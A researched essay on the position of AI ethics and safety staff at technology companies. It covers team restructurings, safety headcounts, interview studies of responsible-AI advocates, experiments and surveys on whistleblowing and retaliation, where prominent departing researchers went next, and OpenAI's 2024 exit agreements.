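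OpenAI's July split of Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, is the best recent test of the defence. TNW reported that after the split no single team saw all the risks, although OpenAI says its head of safety still should. In early August the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold that OpenAI calls critical. This is good evidence that a company can still restrain itself after dividing up such a team. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said who made the decision, since the rules behind it predate the split.

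The defence is strongest for checks on a product about to ship, and weak for research that no current product needs. Former members of Ethics and Society said that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as the race with competitors sped up, and Altman and Brockman openly preferred work on models already in development. A product group has much more use for someone who can test next month's release than for someone studying a system that may not exist for years, so long-term research is likely to shrink after a transfer even if everybody keeps a job.

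### Counting safety staff

Olson made the best-known recent count of AI safety staff in March 2026. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises it, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

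Mentat points out that Olson's estimate has no published method or definition of a safety job. The gap between OpenAI and xAI is too wide for differing definitions to explain, but a single count cannot show whether xAI cut its safety staff or never hired many. Some serious losses also barely change the total. The three researchers whose dismissals Chan reported would be only 1.5% of OpenAI's 200.

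*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers the whole field, including nonprofits. It lists the organisations known to work on AI safety and estimates the full-time staff at each, in some cases from the organisation's published research. The estimated total rose from 400 in 2022 to about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical work. The estimates are rough, and one reader was surprised at how low the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were. Still, the field grew during the years of the closures, though some of the growth took place outside the companies that closed teams.

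Neither count tracks one company over time, so neither can show whether a company cut its safety staff. OpenAI could be tracked this way. Mentat notes that three days after Olson's column, reports appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. It would have to hire almost 200 more safety staff to keep their share of the workforce the same.

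## What interviews with ethics and safety staff found

In six interview studies published between 2019 and 2025, researchers asked ethics and safety staff how much they could change at their companies, which headcounts don't measure. The interviewees talked less about dismissals and closures than about friendly colleagues who were free to ignore them.

### Who took part

In the earliest study, on "ethics owners", Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at well-known companies and drew on wider fieldwork in the industry. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses interviews from late 2019 with people whose work directly affected AI products to describe what helps or blocks them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what stops companies from carrying out their own principles. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff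 and Mayer, 2024) examines whether ethics procedures change products.

Two studies included people with other jobs. For the 2025 conference paper *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu spoke to employees who called themselves advocates of responsible AI (RAI), whether or not their employer paid them for it. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), Malone-Gawu asked people who build or oversee AI about their experience of bias.

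| Study | Interviews | Who they were | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Staff of 19 organisations, in product, legal, policy, engineering and other jobs; 11 did the ethics work as volunteers | Convenience, then referrals from interviewees |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics staff; four worked in machine learning without an ethics role | Messages to more than 150 people, referrals and LinkedIn's suggestions |
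| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | Engineers, managers and researchers from 8 companies who had worked on AI ethics in the past three years | LinkedIn, personal contacts, online ethics groups and referrals |
| Duran and colleagues | 22 | 16 people at one company and 6 elsewhere; only 8 had responsible AI in their job description | Discussion groups, mailing lists and referrals |
| Malone-Gawu | 9 | Data scientists, founders, consultants and others with at least three years' experience | LinkedIn searches for phrases such as "Responsible AI", and referrals |

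Malone-Gawu usually counts nine participants, but lists ten in a table and mentions eleven in one passage. The dissertation also covers AI workers in general, so it is the weakest of the six as evidence about ethics staff.

### Policies that do not reach the product

Ali and colleagues explain their findings with decoupling, a concept from the sociology of organisations that describes a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does. Decoupling tends to appear when outsiders demand a reform that has little to do with the organisation's main business. It can also appear when managers don't see the work. A school principal, for example, can announce a new way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to check whether teachers have adopted it.

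Sometimes employees don't follow the policy. In other cases they follow it, but their work does little to produce the intended result. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is prone to this second kind of gap because its results are hard to measure. This criticism differs from an accusation of ethics washing, because a company may employ sincere people who carry out real reviews and still end up with much the same products.

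One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described an ethics team that had managed to add a fairness measure to the platform its company uses to test new versions of products. Getting it included, the interviewee said, "is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Ali and colleagues name launch deadlines, numerical targets and constant reorganisation as three barriers that keep ethics work from reaching the product. Deadlines matter because leaders time launches to beat investors' expectations, and product managers control the time and money. Ethics staff's co-workers seldom opposed their advice in principle, but often said they had no time for it before the launch. Ethics staff had better experiences with teams that consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came to them only after training the model, when changes would cause delays.

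Targets are a problem for fairness work because fairness, unlike revenue or clicks, rarely has its own metric. A doctoral student whom the researchers call James spent an internship looking for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by slowing users down to reduce harm. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. He compared the task to predicting the future, and it is hard to see how anyone could have met the standard before the harm occurred.

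James also had three bosses in three months. Such reorganisations hurt ethics staff more than most, because ethics staff rely on people who trust them and have to build that trust again when those people move. Ahlawat and colleagues found some support for the companies' case for putting ethics staff into product groups, since ethics teams inside engineering and product divisions knew more about upcoming plans. But this helps only if companies leave people in place long enough to use what they know.

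Some product staff hardly knew the ethics teams existed. When Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A director at another firm told them he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the business for racial bias several times. These seven people are not a representative sample of the industry, but few others in these studies speak from the product side.

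Metcalf and colleagues had earlier attributed the difficulty to the industry's beliefs, arguing that ethics work risked being absorbed into three older ones: that the most talented people should decide, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market is the final judge. In *Ethics Owners*, a separate report, Moss and Metcalf add that technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, while harms depend on particular circumstances. The barriers that Ali and colleagues describe seem to reflect these beliefs, applied through schedules and bonuses. For instance, a company that trusts the market to judge will naturally ask an intern to express harm as lost revenue.

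### Three months before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release an image generator in three months. An ethics reviewer can examine it but has no veto, so she depends on the trust and favours she has built up with colleagues. Most details of this invented example come from the interviews by Ali and colleagues and by Ahlawat and colleagues.

1. She has to find out about the launch. No rule obliges the product team to tell her, and some teams keep their release dates quiet. She hears of it from a friend on the team, who is doing her a favour.
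2. She needs to test the version that customers will use. One real product team did not provide this, and the ethics staff had to write their own programs to collect the product's output. She asks an engineer to help. As one interviewee said of engineers, "you can't ping them too much".
3. Her tests require people to label new data, and she has no budget for it. She asks the product manager to pay from the project's funds.
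4. She finds a serious problem and must present it without making the team defensive. She works out who has influence there and gets them into the room. She avoids the word "fairness" and says she wants to help build a better product.
5. She asks the team to remove a capability that people could misuse. Until now she has only measured things, which delayed nobody. The team sees the capability as a selling point and refuses, but accepts stricter limits elsewhere. In other cases a team might add a list of forbidden words, which is quick but leaves the underlying fault. One such list broke other systems at the company.
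6. She can appeal to a vice president, but may not find one willing to hold up a colleague's launch. Even if she wins, the team has less reason to tell her about its next product.
7. After the launch, she can't easily prove that the limits prevented any harm, while the team remembers the trouble she caused. If the misuse she warned of makes the news, she is the person who knew. Then a reorganisation gives her a new product team, and she starts building goodwill from nothing.

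If a lawyer says that a regulation requires a change, the team will usually make it, and the reviewer doesn't have to use up any goodwill. That helps explain why many interviewees in both studies wanted more regulation, though some of Ali and colleagues' participants feared that the rules would be too uniform to suit every product.

A compulsory review would also spare her the first step and some of the second. At companies with established release checks, product teams expected the review and thought about possible harms beforehand. But a formal procedure does not determine who decides. An applied scientist at one such company recalled being told, three months before a major launch, to do their best, but also that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

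Rakova and colleagues heard a more radical proposal at a workshop they held at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to stop a system without being overruled. The participants came from universities, governments and campaign groups as well as industry.

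Not all ethics staff want that power. The applied scientist whom managers told to expect no influence still thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their role as providing information. Some may have lowered their expectations to fit the job. But they also have a point, because a reviewer who is accountable only for harm has little reason to approve anything risky, however useful.

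### Tempered radicals

Employees in the reviewer's position have to criticise the company while keeping its trust. Rakova and colleagues call such people "tempered radicals", a term from the management scholar Debra Meyerson. Tempered radicals change a company through small, persistent steps and present their aims in terms that suit its interests. Coxon instead resigned and denounced the whole industry on X.

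Duran and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how such employees work, though they do not use the phrase. They identify 14 tactics and group them by the obstacle each one addresses.

| Obstacle | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Colleagues have not heard of responsible AI | Speak up when the subject is relevant; use real or personal examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to company policy; appeal to values they already hold, such as privacy |
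| Colleagues see the advocate as an opponent | Offer a partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the vocabulary of responsible AI; talk through how the system could cause harm |
| Nobody is sure whether the product raises a concern | Consult people with different expertise; write something short and specific |
| Nobody is sure how to fix it | Accept partial improvements; build a network of allies |

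One advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, all marked red, and told them how many people and how much time it would take to improve. Another told a product team that it was already doing responsible AI without knowing it, because its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails counted as a protection against harm. A third compared company policy to a hammer and advised tapping the nail lightly first so that someone else might finish the job.

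These tactics are polite and probably often effective, but they limit what advocates can ask for. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release. Their interviewees could rarely get action on a problem unless it threatened a lawsuit, spoiled the product for many users or had already caused a scandal. A product manager who worked on fairness told them that when the work addressed no legal risk and had a real downside for the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

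An engineer on another team wanted to promote better local content for people interested in civic life. The product team resisted because there was too little of this content to affect its main targets. Elsewhere, a team that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users had to focus on legal compliance. One member felt they were now serving the company rather than the people who would use its products.

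Avoiding the word "ethics" has another drawback. A colleague who fixes a problem because it is bad for business learns nothing about what to do when a harmful feature is good for business, so the next reviewer will have to find another commercial reason.

Small steps can lead to larger changes, however. Ahlawat and colleagues describe optional release checks that ethics staff had to urge product teams to use, and that became compulsory once leaders backed them. A tool that one team built to handle sensitive content during a period of public unrest or elections grew into a wider project. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Duran and colleagues suggest that future researchers study how well their 14 tactics work.

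### The cost to the individual

Decoupling also moves risk from the organisation to its employees. The company gets credit for publishing a principle, but one person has to decide whether to invoke it against a particular launch. Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk. A man they call Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who noticed a problem at the last moment and then had to become a whistleblower. He saw no protections for himself, and he thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions.

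A less visible risk is that ethics work can hurt a person's chances of promotion. Time spent on an ethics problem may not count towards the company's targets, or may look like obstruction. Volunteers are in the weakest position, and Rakova and colleagues found that many had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models being prepared for release. These volunteers had gone far beyond their own jobs, sometimes at a risk to their careers.

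All the later studies report strain. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees spoke of stress, and some had left their organisations within about a year, though the researchers do not say why. One of Duran and colleagues' advocates said that asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again" had hurt their self-esteem. Others questioned how long they could continue, or began to work only with colleagues who already cared. Working only with receptive colleagues protects the advocate, but it leaves alone the least interested product teams, which may need the most scrutiny. Malone-Gawu reports "ethical fatigue" among AI workers who felt that responsibility was spread so widely that nobody held it.

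Many of Ali and colleagues' participants thought the work was harder on people from marginalised groups. A Black woman they call Ayesha gave two reasons. She said people who have experienced discrimination are more likely to treat the work as a vocation, so they speak up more often, and that they also get worse reactions. Some of the pushback reminded her of white supremacist threads online, and she felt she had to answer it gracefully.

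An advocate in Duran and colleagues' study had a similar experience after working with managers on a presentation about what customers wanted. An executive took it as an accusation that the company's technology was racist, and kept returning to race. These are a few people's accounts, with no comparison of how white colleagues fared when they raised the same points, and Dave, who is white, felt the pressure too. Still, two research teams independently heard similar accounts, and both of Ayesha's reasons are plausible.

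Many participants also cited Gebru's exit from Google to Ali and colleagues as proof of the danger. They mostly knew about it from the news, so their accounts add nothing to the evidence about Google, but they do show that a single departure can change how other ethics staff judge their own position.

### Outside pressure as a tool

Insiders do not always welcome outside critics, but they can use the prospect of outside criticism to raise concerns at work. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", a reference to the American investigative news organisation. Employees risk little by asking this, because ProPublica does not have to know anything and they do not have to leak. The question also lets them warn of a harm without accusing a colleague of causing it.

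A real scandal temporarily gives ethics staff much more power. In a crisis, the staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues could impose product changes that they could normally only recommend. Some who worked on generative AI said the company had already known about faults that dominated the news after a release, and had chosen not to fix them.

Outside pressure has drawbacks. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described companies that acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. These interviewees wanted companies to look for harms in advance. A company that waits for a scandal will also favour the fix that ends it soonest. Slow or invisible harms may never cause a scandal, because they attract less press coverage.

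Rakova and colleagues observe that at academic conferences on AI and society, people who offer practical methods sometimes meet open discomfort or disapproval from staff of large companies. They add that the changes company staff achieve may not fit what academics expect. These observations come from the paper's introduction and are not results of the interviews. Three of the four authors worked in industry at least part of the time.

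Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews suggest that the discomfort arises partly because many participants found academic research on subjects such as fairness hard to apply. Much of that research assumes that a company knows its users' demographics, and theirs often did not. Drawing on earlier research about designers, Ahlawat and colleagues also note that ethics staff can seem radical inside the company while their methods look weak to outsiders. An employee who spends six months getting one measure adopted may therefore feel attacked by both coworkers and outside critics.

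### How far the findings can be trusted

The studies agree that ethics staff have responsibility without authority and depend heavily on personal relationships. This agreement is impressive, but the findings are not wholly independent because the later researchers had read the earlier papers. For instance, Ahlawat and colleagues adopted Ali and colleagues' description of ethics staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", along with some of their questions.

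The interview studies differ over how hostile coworkers are. Ali and colleagues heard about mostly agreeable product teams, whereas Ahlawat and colleagues describe "turf wars" and Duran and colleagues treat the belief that advocates are opponents as a major obstacle. Interviewees may have had different situations in mind, since coworkers can be pleasant until someone asks them to delay a launch.

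The two papers also recommend different remedies. Ali and colleagues want collective action, structural reform and protection for whistleblowers, and warn against relying on individuals. Duran and colleagues mainly want companies to recognise, reward and train their advocates until responsible AI becomes routine. This is easier for an employer to accept, and two of the three authors work at the company that supplied 16 of their 22 interviewees. Still, they quote one participant's crude remark that top executives do not care at all.

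Duran and colleagues argue that employees spoke frankly because they knew the research group, but people may also hold back from colleagues they will meet again. Before each recording began, the interviewers described tension as inevitable and productive, which could have encouraged milder answers. The six people from other companies gave very similar accounts, but the researchers found them through referrals, so they may already have resembled the first group. Industry ties are common in the other studies too. One member of Ali's four-author team worked at Google Research, and Stanford's HAI institute introduced Metcalf as a co-founder of the consulting firm Ethical Resolve.

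The six studies rest on about 125 interviews, nearly all with people who agreed to talk about problems in their own work. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who accepted would not be recorded. The people with the most to fear are therefore probably missing, which would make the job look safer than it is. But contented employees may also have seen little reason to take part, which would make the job look worse than it is. The interviews include almost none of the product managers who overruled the ethics staff, so readers cannot tell how often those managers had good reasons.

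None of the researchers set out to interview safety staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most public testimony from those employees comes from people who resigned or lost their jobs, or from journalists' anonymous sources. Some of the findings probably apply to safety staff at these laboratories too. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask executives for chips, much as the reviewer has to ask a product manager for money. But a safety researcher whose chief executive publicly warns of catastrophe does not face the first obstacle on Duran and colleagues' list, having to explain why the subject matters.

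## Surveys, experiments and career records

Interviews cannot establish how often companies punish employees who object, because they include only people who agree to talk. No published survey seems to have measured this at AI companies. Estimates from other industries vary widely. In 2011, about a fifth of American workers who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation, but the share was about four-fifths among people who exposed fraud through lawsuits or the press.

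### What software and AI workers report

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns" about a system they had to work on, what they did about it and how it ended. They advertised the survey on Twitter, message boards and the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow, and at a developers' meetup. Over 87 days in 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them also gave interviews. Nobody knows how many engineers saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown, and engineers with a grievance had more reason to reply. The survey cannot show how common punishment is, but it suggests which objections lead to it.

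Engineers fared worse when their objections threatened more of the business. One engineer found an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company launched a big investigation. When the same engineer warned on another project that rounding off location data would wrongly deny people insurance, the client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender never raised his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI similarly threatened the whole business.

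An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. But a director told an interviewee in the aid sector, whose contract ruled out dismissal, that the sector was small and that their career in it was "pretty much over". Savings made it easier to object, while a temporary work visa made it harder, because visa holders who lose their jobs may have to find another quickly or leave the country. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a big technology company at the time.

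A 2024 survey of 421 developers, described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), found that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most also said they would ignore the problem if their employer put them in a compromising position. If they meant it, few objections reach managers, who therefore seldom have to punish anyone.

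The evidence from AI companies is more limited. *Call on AI Companies*, a post that urges the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that insider is right, counting firings would miss most of the punishment for reporting.

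AIWI, a group that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns, has designed a survey about barriers to speaking up, how employees judge a concern and whom they would tell. It includes trivial questions about the industry that only an insider could answer, to keep out impostors. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects people who are afraid, but it will make companies harder to compare if many skip that question.

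Asking AI company staff about whistleblowing can draw legal threats from their employer. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) instead asked the companies, among other things, which channels staff can use and whether former employees get weaker protection. The companies can describe their policies this way, but only staff can say whether they would dare to use the channels.

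The best available base rates for retaliation come from the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, as summarised by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. Forty-five per cent of workers had observed wrongdoing, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they experienced retaliation, up from about 15% two years earlier. Of those who did not report it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. About 6% of all workers therefore reported wrongdoing and said they experienced retaliation, and about 7% saw wrongdoing but stayed silent at least partly out of fear.

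### Two experiments on reporting

In a laboratory, researchers know who lied and who told the truth, which they rarely know in a real company. In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2012) divided 192 students into societies of twelve, each with four groups of three. In each of nine rounds, a computer gave every player a random number of points, up to 300 in a full group. The players then stated a number and received that many points, whether or not it was true. Members of a group could see one another's real numbers and could report a lie. If anyone did, everyone in the group who had overstated lost three times the excess, and the person who reported gained nothing.

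After the third and sixth rounds, one randomly chosen member had to leave each three-person group. In half the societies, the computer assigned these people to new places at random. In the other half, a newcomer needed the consent of every remaining member, and the members could see whether the newcomer had reported anyone. A player whom every group rejected earned nothing for the next three rounds.

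| Outcome | Random assignment | Members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in which a player overstated | 35% | 53% |
| Players who reported when they saw a lie | 32% | 17% |
| Lies that led to a penalty | 56% | 24% |

On average, 70% of voters vetoed a candidate who had reported someone, against 48% for a candidate who had not. Even voters who had never lied shunned candidates who had reported someone. Only 30% of voters vetoed candidates with suspiciously high earnings, who had probably lied. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest players may have wanted to keep the option of lying later or disliked people who seemed self-righteous, but their experiment cannot separate the two reasons.

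They attribute the fall in reporting mainly to sorting. Honest players who saw a lie were about as willing to report it under either rule, but where members voted, liars gathered in groups. About a fifth of those groups ended up completely dishonest, compared with the 4% expected by chance. If the same thing happens in companies, a team could lose its critics through hiring alone. But the students were playing for a few dollars and their lies hurt nobody, whereas people may think better of a colleague who reports a danger to the public.

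Legal protection makes people more willing to report but can make their reports less credible, as Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). In each of 30 rounds, students formed groups of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could earn 50 points by breaking a fictitious law, which harmed the bystander. The employee could then ask the prosecutor, who didn't know whether the complaint was true, to investigate. Finally, the employer could replace the employee. Half the employees were less productive than a replacement, so the employer had a reason to fire them whether or not they had complained.

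In the main comparison, 120 students played without protection and 120 played under a rule that anyone who filed a report, true or false, kept the job.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
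| More productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection did not significantly change how often employers broke the law. False reports explain only some of the prosecutors' caution. In another version of the experiment, where a report protected an employee only if an investigation confirmed it, false reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among the others, but prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports.

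The experiment also measured retaliation. Without protection, employers fired 30% of the more productive employees who had filed a report and 1% of those who had not, although every such firing cost the employer money. In a version where less productive employees were as good as a replacement, filing a report raised their risk of dismissal from 18% to 77%. Some of the reports were false, so some employers had a fair grievance. But employers retaliated even though the participants were strangers who changed partners every round and had no reputation to defend.

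Investigations in this game always revealed the truth. A regulator who received a warning about a future AI system would have no equally reliable test, so credibility would probably be a bigger problem.

### The careers of people who exposed fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed it. An employee had done so in 27 cases, anonymously in ten of them. Of the 17 named employees, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

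Writers on whistleblowing often repeat this figure, but it rests on 14 people and would have been 71% if two of them had fared better. Nearly a third of the named employees also sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up internally or they had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. Outsiders have much the same difficulty judging contested dismissals at AI companies.

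Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found milder results in a much larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They traced up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that pays people who expose fraud a share of the money the government recovers. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them. About 16% described harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion. In 21% of cases, the company had not retaliated.

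Many of them recovered. Dey and colleagues found career details for 89 people on a professional networking site. The average person had a new job within about a year. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. More than a third changed industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile up to date, so these results probably overstate how well people recovered.

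Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with co-workers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. Over the following ten years, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The loss fell mainly on rank-and-file employees. There was no meaningful difference in divorces or criminal records. But the researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood. Someone who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would show almost no loss, so the true loss may be larger.

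On average, these whistleblowers could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the estimated loss. An AI researcher who warns of a future danger has no prospect of a comparable reward, because the government has no stolen money to recover.

The gap between 22% and 82% is mostly due to the studies counting different people. The workforce survey included people whose manager fixed the problem. Employees usually sue or go to the press after trying to get the problem fixed internally has failed, and in the lawsuits Dey and colleagues read, only 6% of the complaints had led to an internal investigation. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite earlier research that found retaliation rates between 6% and 38%. The risk is probably nearer the low figures for an ethics reviewer who raises a problem in a meeting and nearer the high figures for an employee who publicly accuses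 the company.

### How far fraud resembles a dispute over AI risk

As with fraud, employees come across evidence of AI risk in their normal work, while outsiders would have to search for it. Companies therefore have reason to fear these employees, and regulators and the public need them.

But fraud is illegal, and an investigation can usually establish whether it happened. Dyck and colleagues excluded lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, so most of their whistleblowers could later cite a large settlement as evidence that they had been right. A researcher who resigns because a company is moving too fast may wait years for such evidence, and may never get it if the danger does not materialise. The company has often broken no law, and *Call on AI Companies* points out that an employee who reports a breach of the company's own safety policy may have no legal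 protection.

In other respects, the AI researcher is better off. Someone who has accused an employer of a crime may frighten the next employer, who could be accused too. Disagreeing about the pace of a technology is less personal, and many people in the industry share the worry. The fraud studies therefore probably overstate the danger for someone who leaves with a general warning like Coxon's. They are a better guide for an employee who says the company deceived its customers, investors or the government.

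### Where well-known people went next

The table covers eleven prominent people who worked on AI ethics or safety at Google or OpenAI, or managed people who did, and who left between 2019 and 2024.

| Person | Departure | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | Left Google, 2019 | AI Now Institute |
| Timnit Gebru | Dismissal by Google, 2020 (Google says she resigned) | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) |
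| Margaret Mitchell | Dismissal by Google, 2021 | Hugging Face |
| Samy Bengio | Left Google, 2021 | Apple |
| Alex Hanna | Left Google, 2022 | DAIR |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissal by OpenAI, 2024 | Founded an investment fund |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a competing company |
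| Jan Leike | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Independent research, then founded AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies |

All eleven found or created work related to AI. Five went to companies, five to research institutes or nonprofits, and one into investment. None went straight into government, though Whittaker later advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission before becoming president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

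Leike and Schulman resigned from OpenAI and went directly to a close competitor. None of the three people who were dismissed went to another of the largest AI developers. Gebru and Aschenbrenner started their own organisations, and Mitchell joined a much smaller company. They may not have wanted to return to a large company, or they may have had no offers. Three cases are too few to show a pattern.

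Aschenbrenner has done the best financially. By 2025 his fund managed more than $1.5 billion, invested according to his views about how AI would develop. The essays that made him well known appeared two months after his dismissal, so losing the job may have helped him.

The list is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary employee. These people are on it because journalists wrote about them, and publicity helps people raise money for an institute or attract a new employer. Someone who lost a job quietly and left the field would not appear. Most of the eleven also had rare skills or had led research teams. A company that wants to build advanced AI has few candidates like Leike or Schulman, so it may overlook a public quarrel, especially one with a competitor.

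The labour market for safety researchers also differs from Reuben and Stephenson's game, in which a group gained by filling an empty place but gained no more from someone who had reported a lie than from any other newcomer. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes safety seriously, so hiring a well-known critic of OpenAI improves its reputation as well as its research. Ethics staff have fewer employers of this kind, and Gebru and Hanna, who had objected to the business itself, ended up outside industry.

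### Less prominent staff

A fair study would start with everyone on a team when it closed and follow them all for several years. OpenAI's Superalignment team and Microsoft's Ethics and Society team would be suitable. No published study seems to have done this. A fair study would also need a comparison group, such as engineers from the same company with similar experience, because the job market for AI specialists was unusually strong in these years and would make almost any departure look harmless to a career.

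Until then, the evidence on less prominent people is indirect. The finding that income losses fall mainly on rank-and-file employees suggests that junior staff at AI companies have more to fear than the table implies. The engineers whom Widder and colleagues surveyed worried about bad references from former employers, which can keep someone from being hired without leaving any public record. Some were worse off even when they left by choice. One engineer who wanted to stop building military simulations found that his experience made him most attractive to other companies that built them, and another considered moving to another state to get away from defence contracts.

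Objecting also hurt people in ways that a career record would not show. One interviewee spent several weeks in bed with depression after managers dismissed his concerns. The engineer who had warned about the insurance data stayed detached in later jobs so that it would be easier to leave if someone asked him to do something unethical again.

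## Exit agreements and whistleblower law

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement under which they could lose pay they had already earned if they criticised the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of the first news report. California and the European Union have since begun to protect some AI employees who report dangers, but these protections mainly cover reports to managers or public authorities and offer little help to someone who takes a concern to an outside evaluator.

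### The agreement and the threat to vested equity

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. Its ban on criticism was for life, according to a passage from her article that the programmer Willison (2024) reprinted. Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

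Piper published leaked documents the following week. From the documents, Mowshowitz (2024) notes in *OpenAI Fallout* that the original contract gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims, but OpenAI later demanded a signature within seven. In one exchange, the company's lawyer refused to extend the deadline and discouraged the person from consulting an attorney, though OpenAI did give more time to people who pushed back. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, the company warned instead that it could exclude them from future tender offers, when it lets shareholders sell.

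Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Someone who drafts such agreements for a living contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI, and argued that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause. But the same person thought the seven-day deadline was highly unusual, and did not think it fair to use a release of legal claims to impose lifelong silence.

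Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later without signing the exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million. In a forum thread that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated it at 85% of his family's net worth, with the equity included in the total. If both figures are right, the family would have had roughly $350,000 left. He wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would say. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could discuss.

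Mowshowitz writes that everyone who left OpenAI before Kokotajlo had signed the exit agreement. If so, their silence is poor evidence that they had no complaints.

### OpenAI's reversal and the complaint to the SEC

On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the statement, in which he also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that the leaked documents cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, and those papers gave the company sweeping power to take equity back.

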